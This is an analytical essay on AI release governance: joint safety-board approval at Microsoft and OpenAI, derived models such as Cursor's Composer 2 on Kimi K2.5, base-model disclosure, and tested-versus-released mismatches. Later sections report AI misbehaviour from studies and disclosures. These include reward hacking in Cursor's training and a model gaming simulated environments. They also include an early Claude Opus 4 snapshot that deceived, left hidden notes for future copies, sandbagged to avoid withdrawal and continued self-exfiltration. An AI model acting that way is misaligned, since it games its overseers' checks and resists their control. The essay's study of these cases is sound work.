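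The submission doesn't specify who sat on the board, how members voted or what happened if the two companies disagreed. Requiring review before release implies that the board could withhold approval, but the submission doesn't explicitly mention a veto or any consequences for a company that released a model without approval.

The board's ownership is also a little unclear. Microsoft describes it as joint, while several reports from the 2026 trial call it OpenAI's. An OpenAI board can bind OpenAI's staff but has no obvious power over Microsoft's. Microsoft also says GPT-4 went through the joint review, which could be true of the February launch even if the earlier India test had no approval.

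### What witnesses told the court in 2026

Much of the testimony about the board came from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used OpenAI's safety record to support his case.

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on a team that studied the risks of highly capable AI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

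That concession weakens any claim that the India test endangered people, and a defender of Microsoft could reasonably ask why a low-risk test needed a formal review. Campbell's answer is partly persuasive, because people learn whether a rule is optional from the cases where breaking it has no bad consequences. But it is an argument about habits, and the testimony does not show that skipping this review led anyone to skip a more important one.

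Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, was more concerned with what directors knew. According to Madhyamam, she heard about the India deployment informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. She told the court that the nonprofit board, which was supposed to oversee the company beneath it, had little confidence in the information it was getting. TechCrunch describes the India deployment as one of the warning signs behind the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and McCauley and Helen Toner, another director who had voted to remove him, left the board.

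Toner cast doubt on the reviews themselves. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, she said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, the board might have reviewed and approved the India test, or Sydney, in 2022 without finding the problem.

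Murati's testimony was about a later model and OpenAI's own conduct. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. Lenz, a fact-checking site, quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

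It is less clear what happened to that model. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one, according to a court report in the Piedmont Exedra. But TokenFeed, a much weaker source, reports that Murati made sure the model she was asked about went through the board anyway. If both accounts are about the same model, one is wrong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board should not tolerate the conduct Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed Molo's facts were true, so his opinion isn't evidence that they were.

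OpenAI and Microsoft contested the wider case. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman said on the stand, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance their client from the dispute. Lopatto noted that they kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

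In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's suit because he had sued after the limitation period had ended (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore does not settle whose account of the safety reviews was right.

The evidence is stronger for the India incident than for the one involving the later model. Campbell's testimony agrees with Microsoft's reported confirmation that the India test used GPT-4, and Microsoft had little reason to confirm this if it wasn't true. The claim about the later model rests largely on Murati's memory of two private conversations, though she testified under oath. She had also complained about Altman's management before the board fired him, which is some reason for caution.

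### What the companies' current rules say

Microsoft now has fairly broad contractual access to OpenAI's models. In October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and preserved its rights to model weights and fine-tuning code. Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use came under separate terms that expire sooner. The announcement did not set out a joint procedure for approving releases. According to Fortune (2026), the companies changed their deal again in April 2026, so some of the October terms may no longer apply.

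Each company has its own policy for approving releases. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include arguments that the risk is low or medium after safeguards, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The framework doesn't mention the joint board, so it is unclear whether the board still operates.

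The framework does cover models from other companies, but it sets a high bar. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model for dangerous capabilities when the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If it doesn't know the original figure for another company's frontier model, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. A model with 200 billion weights would therefore have to train on about 2.8 trillion more tokens to reach that threshold:

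$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{6 \times (2 \times 10^{11})} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{12}$$

The kind of human-feedback training The New Yorker described would almost certainly fall far short of this. Other parts of the framework might still apply, since Microsoft also screens any model covered by certain frontier AI laws and repeats its deeper assessments after fine-tuning that might affect dangerous capabilities. But the framework is about weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a chatbot that insults its users would mostly be a matter for Microsoft's general AI governance programme.

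OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The process applies to models "that OpenAI has deployed externally" and to some internal uses. That wording alone doesn't settle whether the process applies when Microsoft deploys the model.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, whose power to stop a release is clearer than any in the public description of the joint board. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with the safety concerns, according to The Decoder. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it would keep its existing authority. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. These powers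 are a check on OpenAI's management, but stopping Microsoft from releasing a version it already holds would require a contractual right, and the companies have not announced one.

### What a working approval rule would have required

An effective rule would have applied from the handover in the summer of 2022. OpenAI would have named the checkpoint, listed the safety training it had and hadn't received, and stated whether Microsoft could study it, build products on it or show it to users. By default, supplying the model would not have counted as approval to release it. These terms would have fit on one page and prevented the later guessing about which version of GPT-4 Bing was running.

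To cover the India test, the rule needed to define experiments as releases. Users in a small trial in one country get the same answers they would get after a launch, though a company can easily convince itself that the trial isn't one. A small trial could still have had a quicker review than a worldwide one, with a cap on the number of users and a named person to read complaints. Microsoft could also have set up its servers to refuse public traffic for any model without an approval on file, and to notify both companies when a trial began, so that an OpenAI director would not have had to learn about the test in conversation after a meeting.

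The people approving the February launch should have seen the results of the India tests, including complaints. Those tests took place outside the laboratory, so they could reveal problems even if Scott is right that no laboratory would have revealed Sydney's behaviour. Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's own forum since November. A single complaint, possibly about an older model, was not enough reason to cancel the launch, but it was enough to test long, argumentative conversations first. The approval should also have covered the exact combination of weights, system prompt, filters and conversation length being released.

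It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have had a veto. It knew the model best, and its reported warning proved accurate. But it was also selling a rival chatbot, and a supplier with an unlimited veto can block a competitor's product and cite safety as the reason. A reasonable compromise would let the supplier pause a release for a fixed period, say two weeks, by giving specific reasons in writing. The partner could then overrule it, but a named executive would have to answer those reasons and sign the decision. Microsoft might well have launched anyway, but there would at least be a record of OpenAI's warning and Microsoft's reasons for rejecting it, instead of anonymous accounts in a newspaper four months later.

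Microsoft acted quickly once the hostile conversations began, and limiting conversation length was a sensible first step. It could do this because it ran the product. The company that serves a model can usually stop it fastest, so the rule should require that company to act when agreed triggers occur, such as repeated threats to users. The supplier needs a way to report a problem and get an answer within hours.

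Every update from OpenAI after March raised the question of approval again, as does any further training by a partner, such as Apple's work on models based on Google's Gemini. Not every update needs a full review, but someone other than the person who wants to ship should decide which ones can skip it. Whoever grants an exemption should put it in writing and send it to the safety board before the release. With a written exemption, Murati could have looked up what the legal department had actually decided instead of having to ask Kwon.

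## Models that partners train further

It is still unclear how much further Microsoft had trained GPT-4 by the time Bing launched in February, and so whether the launch model was OpenAI's or a derived one. With newer partner products, outsiders often know for certain that the partner did extra training, but not which model it started from.

It is easy to tell whether a model is derived from another when its starting weights are known. Cursor at first hid which weights it had started from, Amazon sells customers a choice of starting weights, and Apple and Google have described their starting point in two ways that don't obviously match. In each case, it helps to ask what the new model inherited, who did which part of the training, what the companies disclosed, and who published safety tests.

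### How Kimi turned up in Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. On March 19, 2026, it launched Composer 2, which it called a "frontier-level" coding model. In the launch post, Cursor credited the improvement partly to continued pre-training, which means giving an existing model more of the kind of training it got in its first stage. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) noted that the post didn't name the existing model.

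A developer known as Fynn found it within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local machine that displays each request, and read the name of the model the editor was calling, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. "0317" and "s515" look like a date two days before the launch and a training step, though that is a guess. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

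(The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery instead. VentureBeat's account has the identifier and Fynn's own posts, so it is probably the better one.)

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". So Cursor had permission to use the model but hadn't told its customers it was doing so.

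This had also happened when Cursor released the original Composer in October 2025. Someone asked Cursor researcher Sasha Rush directly whether it was a fine-tuned open model, and Rush replied that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning. Willison called that answer evasive.

The omission also made another of Cursor's claims misleading. According to The Decoder, Sanger had told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained exclusively on code and couldn't help with taxes or write poems. That can only have described Cursor's share of the training, and even for that share, the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "code-dominated" mix. Anyone judging Composer 2's risks from Sanger's description would have assumed that it had learned little about, say, biology, when it was built on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model that had presumably been trained on a great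 deal of it.

### What Composer 2 inherited

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing how well candidate models predicted its codebase, what they knew about coding, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It then trained the model on code, mostly in sequences of 32,000 tokens, before a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it updated all the model's weights through reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

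Cursor probably built Composer 2 from a finished model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry found public weights for the end product but none for an earlier base model, and Cursor has since described its starting point as an open-source checkpoint. Unless Moonshot privately supplied something else, Composer 2 inherited the results of Moonshot's post-training as well as its pre-training, including any safety training and any tendencies Moonshot's model had on political subjects. Cursor then trained the model further with other goals, and how much of this survived is unknown.

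Cursor did publish a comparison of coding skill before and after:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 gained the most over Kimi on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions and which most resembles the training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points above Cursor's figure for Kimi and 0.7 above Moonshot's. Cursor ran Kimi inside its own software, which may not have suited Kimi.

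The main text of the technical report evaluates coding, instruction-following, code quality and how the model handles interruptions, but doesn't test refusals or dangerous abilities. Training rewarded correct and concise code, good style and good communication, and penalized faults such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. None of these rewards or penalties is designed to preserve refusals, and fine-tuning experiments show that refusals can weaken unintentionally.

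Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. A safety report would normally cover this behaviour. A model that behaves differently when it detects a simulation is harder to test, so the company that trained it has a reason to publish what it found.

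### The licence

Moonshot publicly licenses Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with one added condition. Products that use the model or "any derivative works" of it must prominently display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 as requiring the name "Kimi K2", while a Hacker News commenter quoted the K2.5 licence as requiring "Kimi K2.5". Moonshot most likely updated the name for the newer model, and the thresholds are the same in both licences.

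The revenue threshold was $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, and Cursor had announced more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025. VentureBeat therefore suggested that Cursor may not have been meeting the attribution terms at launch. That would follow if only the public licence applied, but a separate commercial agreement can replace a public licence's terms. Moonshot didn't mention the display condition in its statement about the Fireworks partnership. A breach is possible on the public evidence, but Moonshot, the company with standing to complain, did not complain.

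The K2 licence also leaves the meaning of "derivative works" unclear. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised this when the licence appeared, and asked whether the condition would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. Composer 2 clearly counts as a derivative because it contains Kimi's weights, retrained, but it is harder to say whether a model distilled from Kimi's answers would. Moonshot's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 has stricter commercial terms, requiring a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to models, but it also relies on the word "derivatives".

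### Composer 2.5 and what came after

Sanger kept the promise, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the starting checkpoint, which Composer 2 had also used. It also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Cursor had deleted features from working programs and trained the model to rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In the other it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. These disclosures are useful, but two anecdotes can't replace a safety evaluation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor did not disclose the data it had added.

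Cursor has also given figures for how much of each model is its own work. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. (The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pre-training, but VentureBeat and eWeek both have it as compute.) For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor's own training, which leaves 15% for Kimi K2.5 and for Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 itself came from. If Cursor counted the base in the same way both times, its own training compute nearly doubled:

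$$\frac{0.85/0.15}{0.75/0.25} \approx 1.9$$

Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had acquired it. In December, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). The Composer page now has a banner with the new name, but further down it still lists Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5. A reader who skipped that part could easily assume that Composer 2.5 was built on Grok, SpaceX's own family of models.

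The two families are linked through data. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* discloses in a footnote that the model received extra training on anonymised records of how people worked in Cursor. Those records may contain answers from Composer and from other companies' models that Cursor offered. If SpaceXAI trained on any of those answers, Grok 4.5 is partly a distillation of models that the footnote doesn't name.

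### Amazon Nova Forge

Cursor had to start from Kimi K2.5 more or less as Moonshot published it, but Amazon lets customers choose how early in training they start. Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, gives companies access to checkpoints of its Nova models from after pre-training, mid-training and post-training. The customer picks one, trains it further, and runs the result on Amazon's cloud.

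All of these are derived models, and a company could describe its model as "built on Amazon Nova" whether it started from the pre-trained or the post-trained checkpoint. Only a model built from the post-trained checkpoint inherits Amazon's full safety training, but starting from the pre-trained checkpoint leaves more room to teach the model a new field, such as chemistry.

Nova Forge's main attraction is data mixing. A model trained only on a company's own documents tends to lose some of its general skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Amazon therefore lets customers blend their data with data it has curated for Nova. The customer sets the share of its own data in the mix and can also set the proportions of Amazon's data by category. If the customer's share is 25%, Amazon still selected the other three quarters of the training data. Even when the customer runs the training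 stage, a record that lists it as "trained by the customer" would be incomplete, because both companies helped choose the data.

Amazon also lets customers adjust content moderation in areas such as safety, security and sensitive content. For its standard Nova models, it requires an approved business reason. A company that analyses malware, for example, needs a model that will discuss it. Amazon keeps other protections fixed, including those against harm to children. This design is sensible, but two customers could start from one checkpoint, train on similar data and still end up with models that refuse different requests because Amazon had approved different settings.

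Amazon is more permissive about testing than many developers. The general service terms for its cloud allow customers to benchmark its services and publish the results if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may benchmark the customer's products. In its responsible AI policy, Amazon also tells customers who use AI for consequential decisions to assess the risks and test for them. Its evaluation tools for customised Nova models include StrongREJECT, a public test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a customer could compare refusals before and after its own training without building a test.

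None of this obliges the customer to publish what it finds. Amazon can report on the Nova models it releases, but only the customer knows what the final model is for. Most likely, the public will see a safety report for Nova and nothing for the model built from it. But Amazon is in a much stronger position than OpenAI was with Bing or Moonshot was with Cursor, because the derived model runs on Amazon's servers. Amazon could therefore require a refusal test before serving it.

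### Apple and Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. They said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". An Apple executive later said the models were refined using Gemini's outputs.

The first description suggests that Apple started from Gemini's weights, although "based on" could also cover other arrangements. The second describes distillation. Both could be true if Apple started from a Gemini checkpoint and then trained it on answers from a stronger Gemini model. The method might also differ between models in the family, because Apple needs both a model small enough to fit on a phone and a far larger one that runs in a data centre.

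For someone trying to work out which safety results apply, the difference is large:

| | Apple started from Gemini weights | Apple trained its own model on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What a record must name | The checkpoint, and the training it had already had | The Gemini version that wrote the answers, and the model Apple started from |
| What Google's tests show | Probable abilities of Apple's model, and less about its refusals | Facts about the teacher, and only hints about the student |
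| How a hidden flaw could pass on | Directly, in the weights | Through the answers, mostly if the two models share an ancestor |
| Whose safety training it had at the start | Google's, if the checkpoint came late enough | Apple's, if any |

A record of distillation needs some details that a record of weights does not. Gemini's answers depend on its system prompt and filters as well as its weights, so Apple would have to note which prompt and filters were active. It would also need to record which questions it asked and which answers it discarded. If Apple both distilled Gemini and trained a model from Gemini's weights, it would have to record the full lineage, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base, and a record of only the distillation or only the weights would not reveal that risk.

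A basic description of a model's lineage can be short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The name gives the teacher model (R1), the training method (distillation), and the model whose weights DeepSeek started from (the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama).

In their two descriptions, Apple and Google don't say which Gemini version was involved, whether Apple received weights, what safety training those weights had, or which of Apple's models the arrangement covers. We can't tell whether Apple's models meet the definition of a derived model without knowing at least whether Apple received weights. Google's published tests of Gemini therefore can't replace tests of Siri, and the useful evidence would have to come from Apple, about the models it ships.

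### Companies that advertised the ancestor

Some companies have included the base model's name in the name of their own version. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 under the MIT licence. R1 refused many questions about subjects sensitive in China, or answered them with the Chinese government's position.

Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776 a month later. It had identified about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer them. It then tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and checked that its mathematics and reasoning had not got worse. In April, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, trained on roughly 350,000 examples on blocked topics and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft reported that its model answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776,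 and produced less harmful content than either R1 or Perplexity's version.

That comparison was possible because the two newer models were known to have the same parent. A reader can see what the parent did, what each company changed, and how the results differed. The companies ran these tests themselves and mostly measured the faults they had each set out to fix, but they still published more than Cursor did about Composer 2's refusals.

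The difference in disclosure reflects commercial incentives rather than character. Perplexity and Microsoft were selling a repaired R1, so naming the base model helped them market it. Cursor was selling its own research, a claim that was weakened by its use of another company's base model. Companies will tend not to disclose a base model voluntarily when it is embarrassing, which is often when customers most want to know about it.

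### Should companies have to name the base?

The best reason to name the base model is that a model trained from it can inherit its flaws. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. In the most striking example, R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to about 27% when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet. Ordinary coding benchmarks would not reveal this. A company that had built a coding tool on R1 would have known to check for the flaw, but its customers would have known only if the company had told them it used R1. There is no evidence of such a flaw in Kimi K2.5 or Composer. If someone finds one later, Cursor's users will know that it concerns them, which they could not have learned from the launch post for Composer 2.

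Licences are a weaker reason to disclose the base model. A condition such as Moonshot's gives customers some interest in knowing the base, because a licence dispute could disrupt a product they depend on. But such a dispute is mainly for the two companies to resolve, and they can do so by private agreement.

The pressure has been strongest in security review, at least in the United States. In November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models in American products. According to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026), Anysphere had told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Some of the worry about Chinese models confuses the risk of code being sent to China with the risk that the weights themselves contain something unwanted.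 Weights that run on American servers don't send code to China, and during Composer 2's training the copies that generated its attempts at tasks ran in the US and Europe. The second risk remains, and to judge it a reviewer needs to know the exact base model, because the nationality of the company that made it is a poor substitute.

Companies have real reasons not to name the model they started from. Cursor paid to find out which open model responded best to its training, and naming that model gives competitors the result. Cursor was also competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while buying their models, so looking like a serious developer had commercial value. And some customers would have rejected Composer 2 without evaluating it because its base was Chinese. Still, the secret lasted only a few hours, and Cursor's later conduct suggests that keeping it wasn't worth much. Within the month, Cursor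 published a long technical report that named the base, described the training stages and gave Kimi's scores. It named the base again when it launched Composer 2.5. Although the base was already known by then, Cursor could have kept the details of its training private, and it chose to publish many of them.

A supplier's contract may also forbid a partner from identifying an unreleased checkpoint, which could well be Apple's situation. The partner could then publicly name the model family and say whether it used weights, outputs or both, and disclose the checkpoint in confidence to an outside evaluator. I don't see how disclosing the use of weights would reveal a trade secret.

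Even if Cursor's training accounts for 85% of the compute used for Composer 2.5, that share is a poor measure of how much the model's origin in Kimi still matters. In reinforcement learning, a large part of the compute goes to having the model attempt tasks, and those attempts change the weights only through the updates that follow. A company can use far more compute than the original developer and still leave much of what the model knows in place. The share of compute also doesn't indicate which behaviours changed.

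Cursor's own research, however, suggests that the base model still affects the final product after further training. The team gave three copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pre-training. It then put all three through the same small round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before those two steps earned higher rewards after them. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarised the lesson as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". This is modest evidence because it comes from three copies of one model, and it concerns skill rather than safety. But if a company selects its base carefully because the base affects the final product, it can't easily argue that its customers have no use for information about that base.

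The objection does refute a stronger claim that people sometimes make, that knowing the base model tells you how the product behaves. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, and its refusals could have changed as much in either direction. Putting Moonshot's name on the product wouldn't make Moonshot's safety results apply to it, but it would help a buyer decide what to check. Someone who knows that Composer 2.5 came from Kimi K2.5 can collect the faults that researchers have found in Kimi and test Composer for them, perhaps in an afternoon. Without the name, they would have to guess which of a few dozen possible base models to start with.

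## Whether the tested model is the released model

A buyer who reads about Kimi K2.5 before testing Composer 2.5 knows that they are different models. Mistakes are easier to make when a developer tests and releases a model under the same name. The tested model is the version someone evaluated, and the released model is the version the developer approved for use. Readers tend to assume these are the same, so even an accurate test report can mislead them if the versions differ.

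The two can match more or less closely:

| Match | What the tested and released models share | What a test result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Weights and safeguards | Claims about both ability and behaviour, at the settings used in the test |
| Weights match | Weights, but not safeguards | Claims about what the model can do; the product's responses need their own test |
| Run match | A training run, but not a checkpoint | Often a fair estimate of ability, and much weaker evidence about behaviour |

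"Safeguards" here means measures the developer adds outside the weights to limit misuse, such as filters and the safety instructions in a system prompt. Safety training doesn't count, because it changes the weights. A helpful-only version of Heron and the Heron that customers get therefore have only a run match, even if engineers made both in the same week. The last row of the table relies on the evidence that abilities carry over between versions better than tendencies do.

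Anthropic measured the effect of changing only the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests without the extra safeguards it later shipped with, and to 98.76% with them. Anthropic had designed those safeguards mainly for biological risks, and when it re-ran the biology prompts, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. A small difference in the overall average can therefore hide a large difference in the area the safeguards target.

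### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to look for blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo received an early snapshot. According to Anthropic's summary in the system card, this snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes persisted in its deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also deliberately underperform on a test after learning that a high score would get it withdrawn.

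Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way. The attempts would probably have failed in practice, and the snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. Apollo still wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic did not release that snapshot. The company's own testers had found that early versions would follow almost any harmful instruction in a system prompt. When a system prompt told one of them to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched a simulated market for weapons-grade nuclear material and recommended a seller. Others gave advice on making explosives and on attacking infrastructure.

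While looking for the cause, Anthropic found that it had left out a fine-tuning dataset by mistake. That was the only dataset that included harmful system prompts, so the model presumably had little training in resisting them. Anthropic put the dataset back, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, and it also made several other kinds of changes to its safety fine-tuning.

The changes appear to have worked. In one test, a system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied much less often, at the rate of earlier Claude models. The final model generally did seriously harmful things only when given both a harmful system prompt and a long prefill, which is text a user writes as the start of the model's answer.

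Anthropic attributed most, but not all, of what Apollo saw to the model's excessive deference to system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the ordinary instructions of a helpful assistant, so a model with this fault would do badly on them. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

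Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final model would have been the obvious check, but Anthropic had no such results when it published the card. It wrote that the final model probably behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models" in scenarios like these, based on similar ones in its own automated audits.

That is reasonable evidence. Anthropic's own tests had found much the same behaviour in the early snapshot, so they could clearly detect the problem. But Anthropic had hired Apollo because in-house tests can have blind spots, and more in-house tests can't show that none are left. Further training also didn't remove every fault. When a test scenario made it appear that an early version had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model.

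Apollo's advice therefore applied to a version that matched the released model only in its training run. It does not follow that Anthropic released a model Apollo had told it not to release, or that the released model had passed Apollo's tests.

### The two versions of o3

With Claude Opus 4, the tested version probably behaved worse than the released one. With OpenAI's o3, the tested version scored much better. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 along with its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April, and the nonprofit behind the test ran it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives both sets of scores, on 100 puzzles that are not fully public:

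| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | High reasoning effort | No reliable score |

"Low" and "high" mean different things for the preview and the released model. ARC Prize had reported that the preview made 6 attempts at each puzzle with low compute and 1,024 with high compute. For the released model, "low", "medium" and "high" set how long it reasons before answering.

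Missing answers do not explain the gap. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's lower figure. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to about 93%. It also tended to finish easier puzzles first, so the 82% is probably too high, and ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard.

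OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had tuned the released model for chat and other products and added image input. It had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not directly train the released model on ARC-AGI-1. The preview had also used more computing power per puzzle than OpenAI offered customers. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap between the two models' scores.

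The two versions share a training run at most, and OpenAI may have trained them separately. The case also shows why evaluators need to report the test settings even when the tested and released models match fully. Ability scores depend on how much computing power the model is given, and abilities that look stable across checkpoints can still vary a great deal with how long the model is allowed to work.

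Whether the mismatch is a problem depends on how the score is used. A customer who expected December's performance in April would have been disappointed. But a test with nearly unlimited computing power is a useful warning for someone worried about dangerous abilities, because computing power gets cheaper and a later model might reach the same level at an ordinary price.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

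Meta's case is harder to defend. In April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release, which its announcement called an experimental chat version. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it about a week later.

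A drop of 30 places can exaggerate the difference in quality, because many models have similar scores. Meta disclosed the experimental version, but it gave the score in the announcement of a different model with nearly the same name. Most readers will have taken it for the score of the model they could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters, and that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to. It updated its leaderboard policies, saying it wanted evaluations to be fair and reproducible, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. Because the released model's weights were public, LMArena could test it without Meta's help. With a closed model, it would have relied on the developer to supply the right version.

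The score had a second problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and reports only the best result, that result will be about two standard errors too high on average, purely by chance.

### Why testers get early versions

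Outside testers often have to work on an unfinished model. A thorough evaluation can take weeks, and the developer is usually still training the model during that time and may pick the final checkpoint shortly before launch. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe developers writing their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. If testers wait for the final version, the developer must either delay the launch or give them only a few days to test it.

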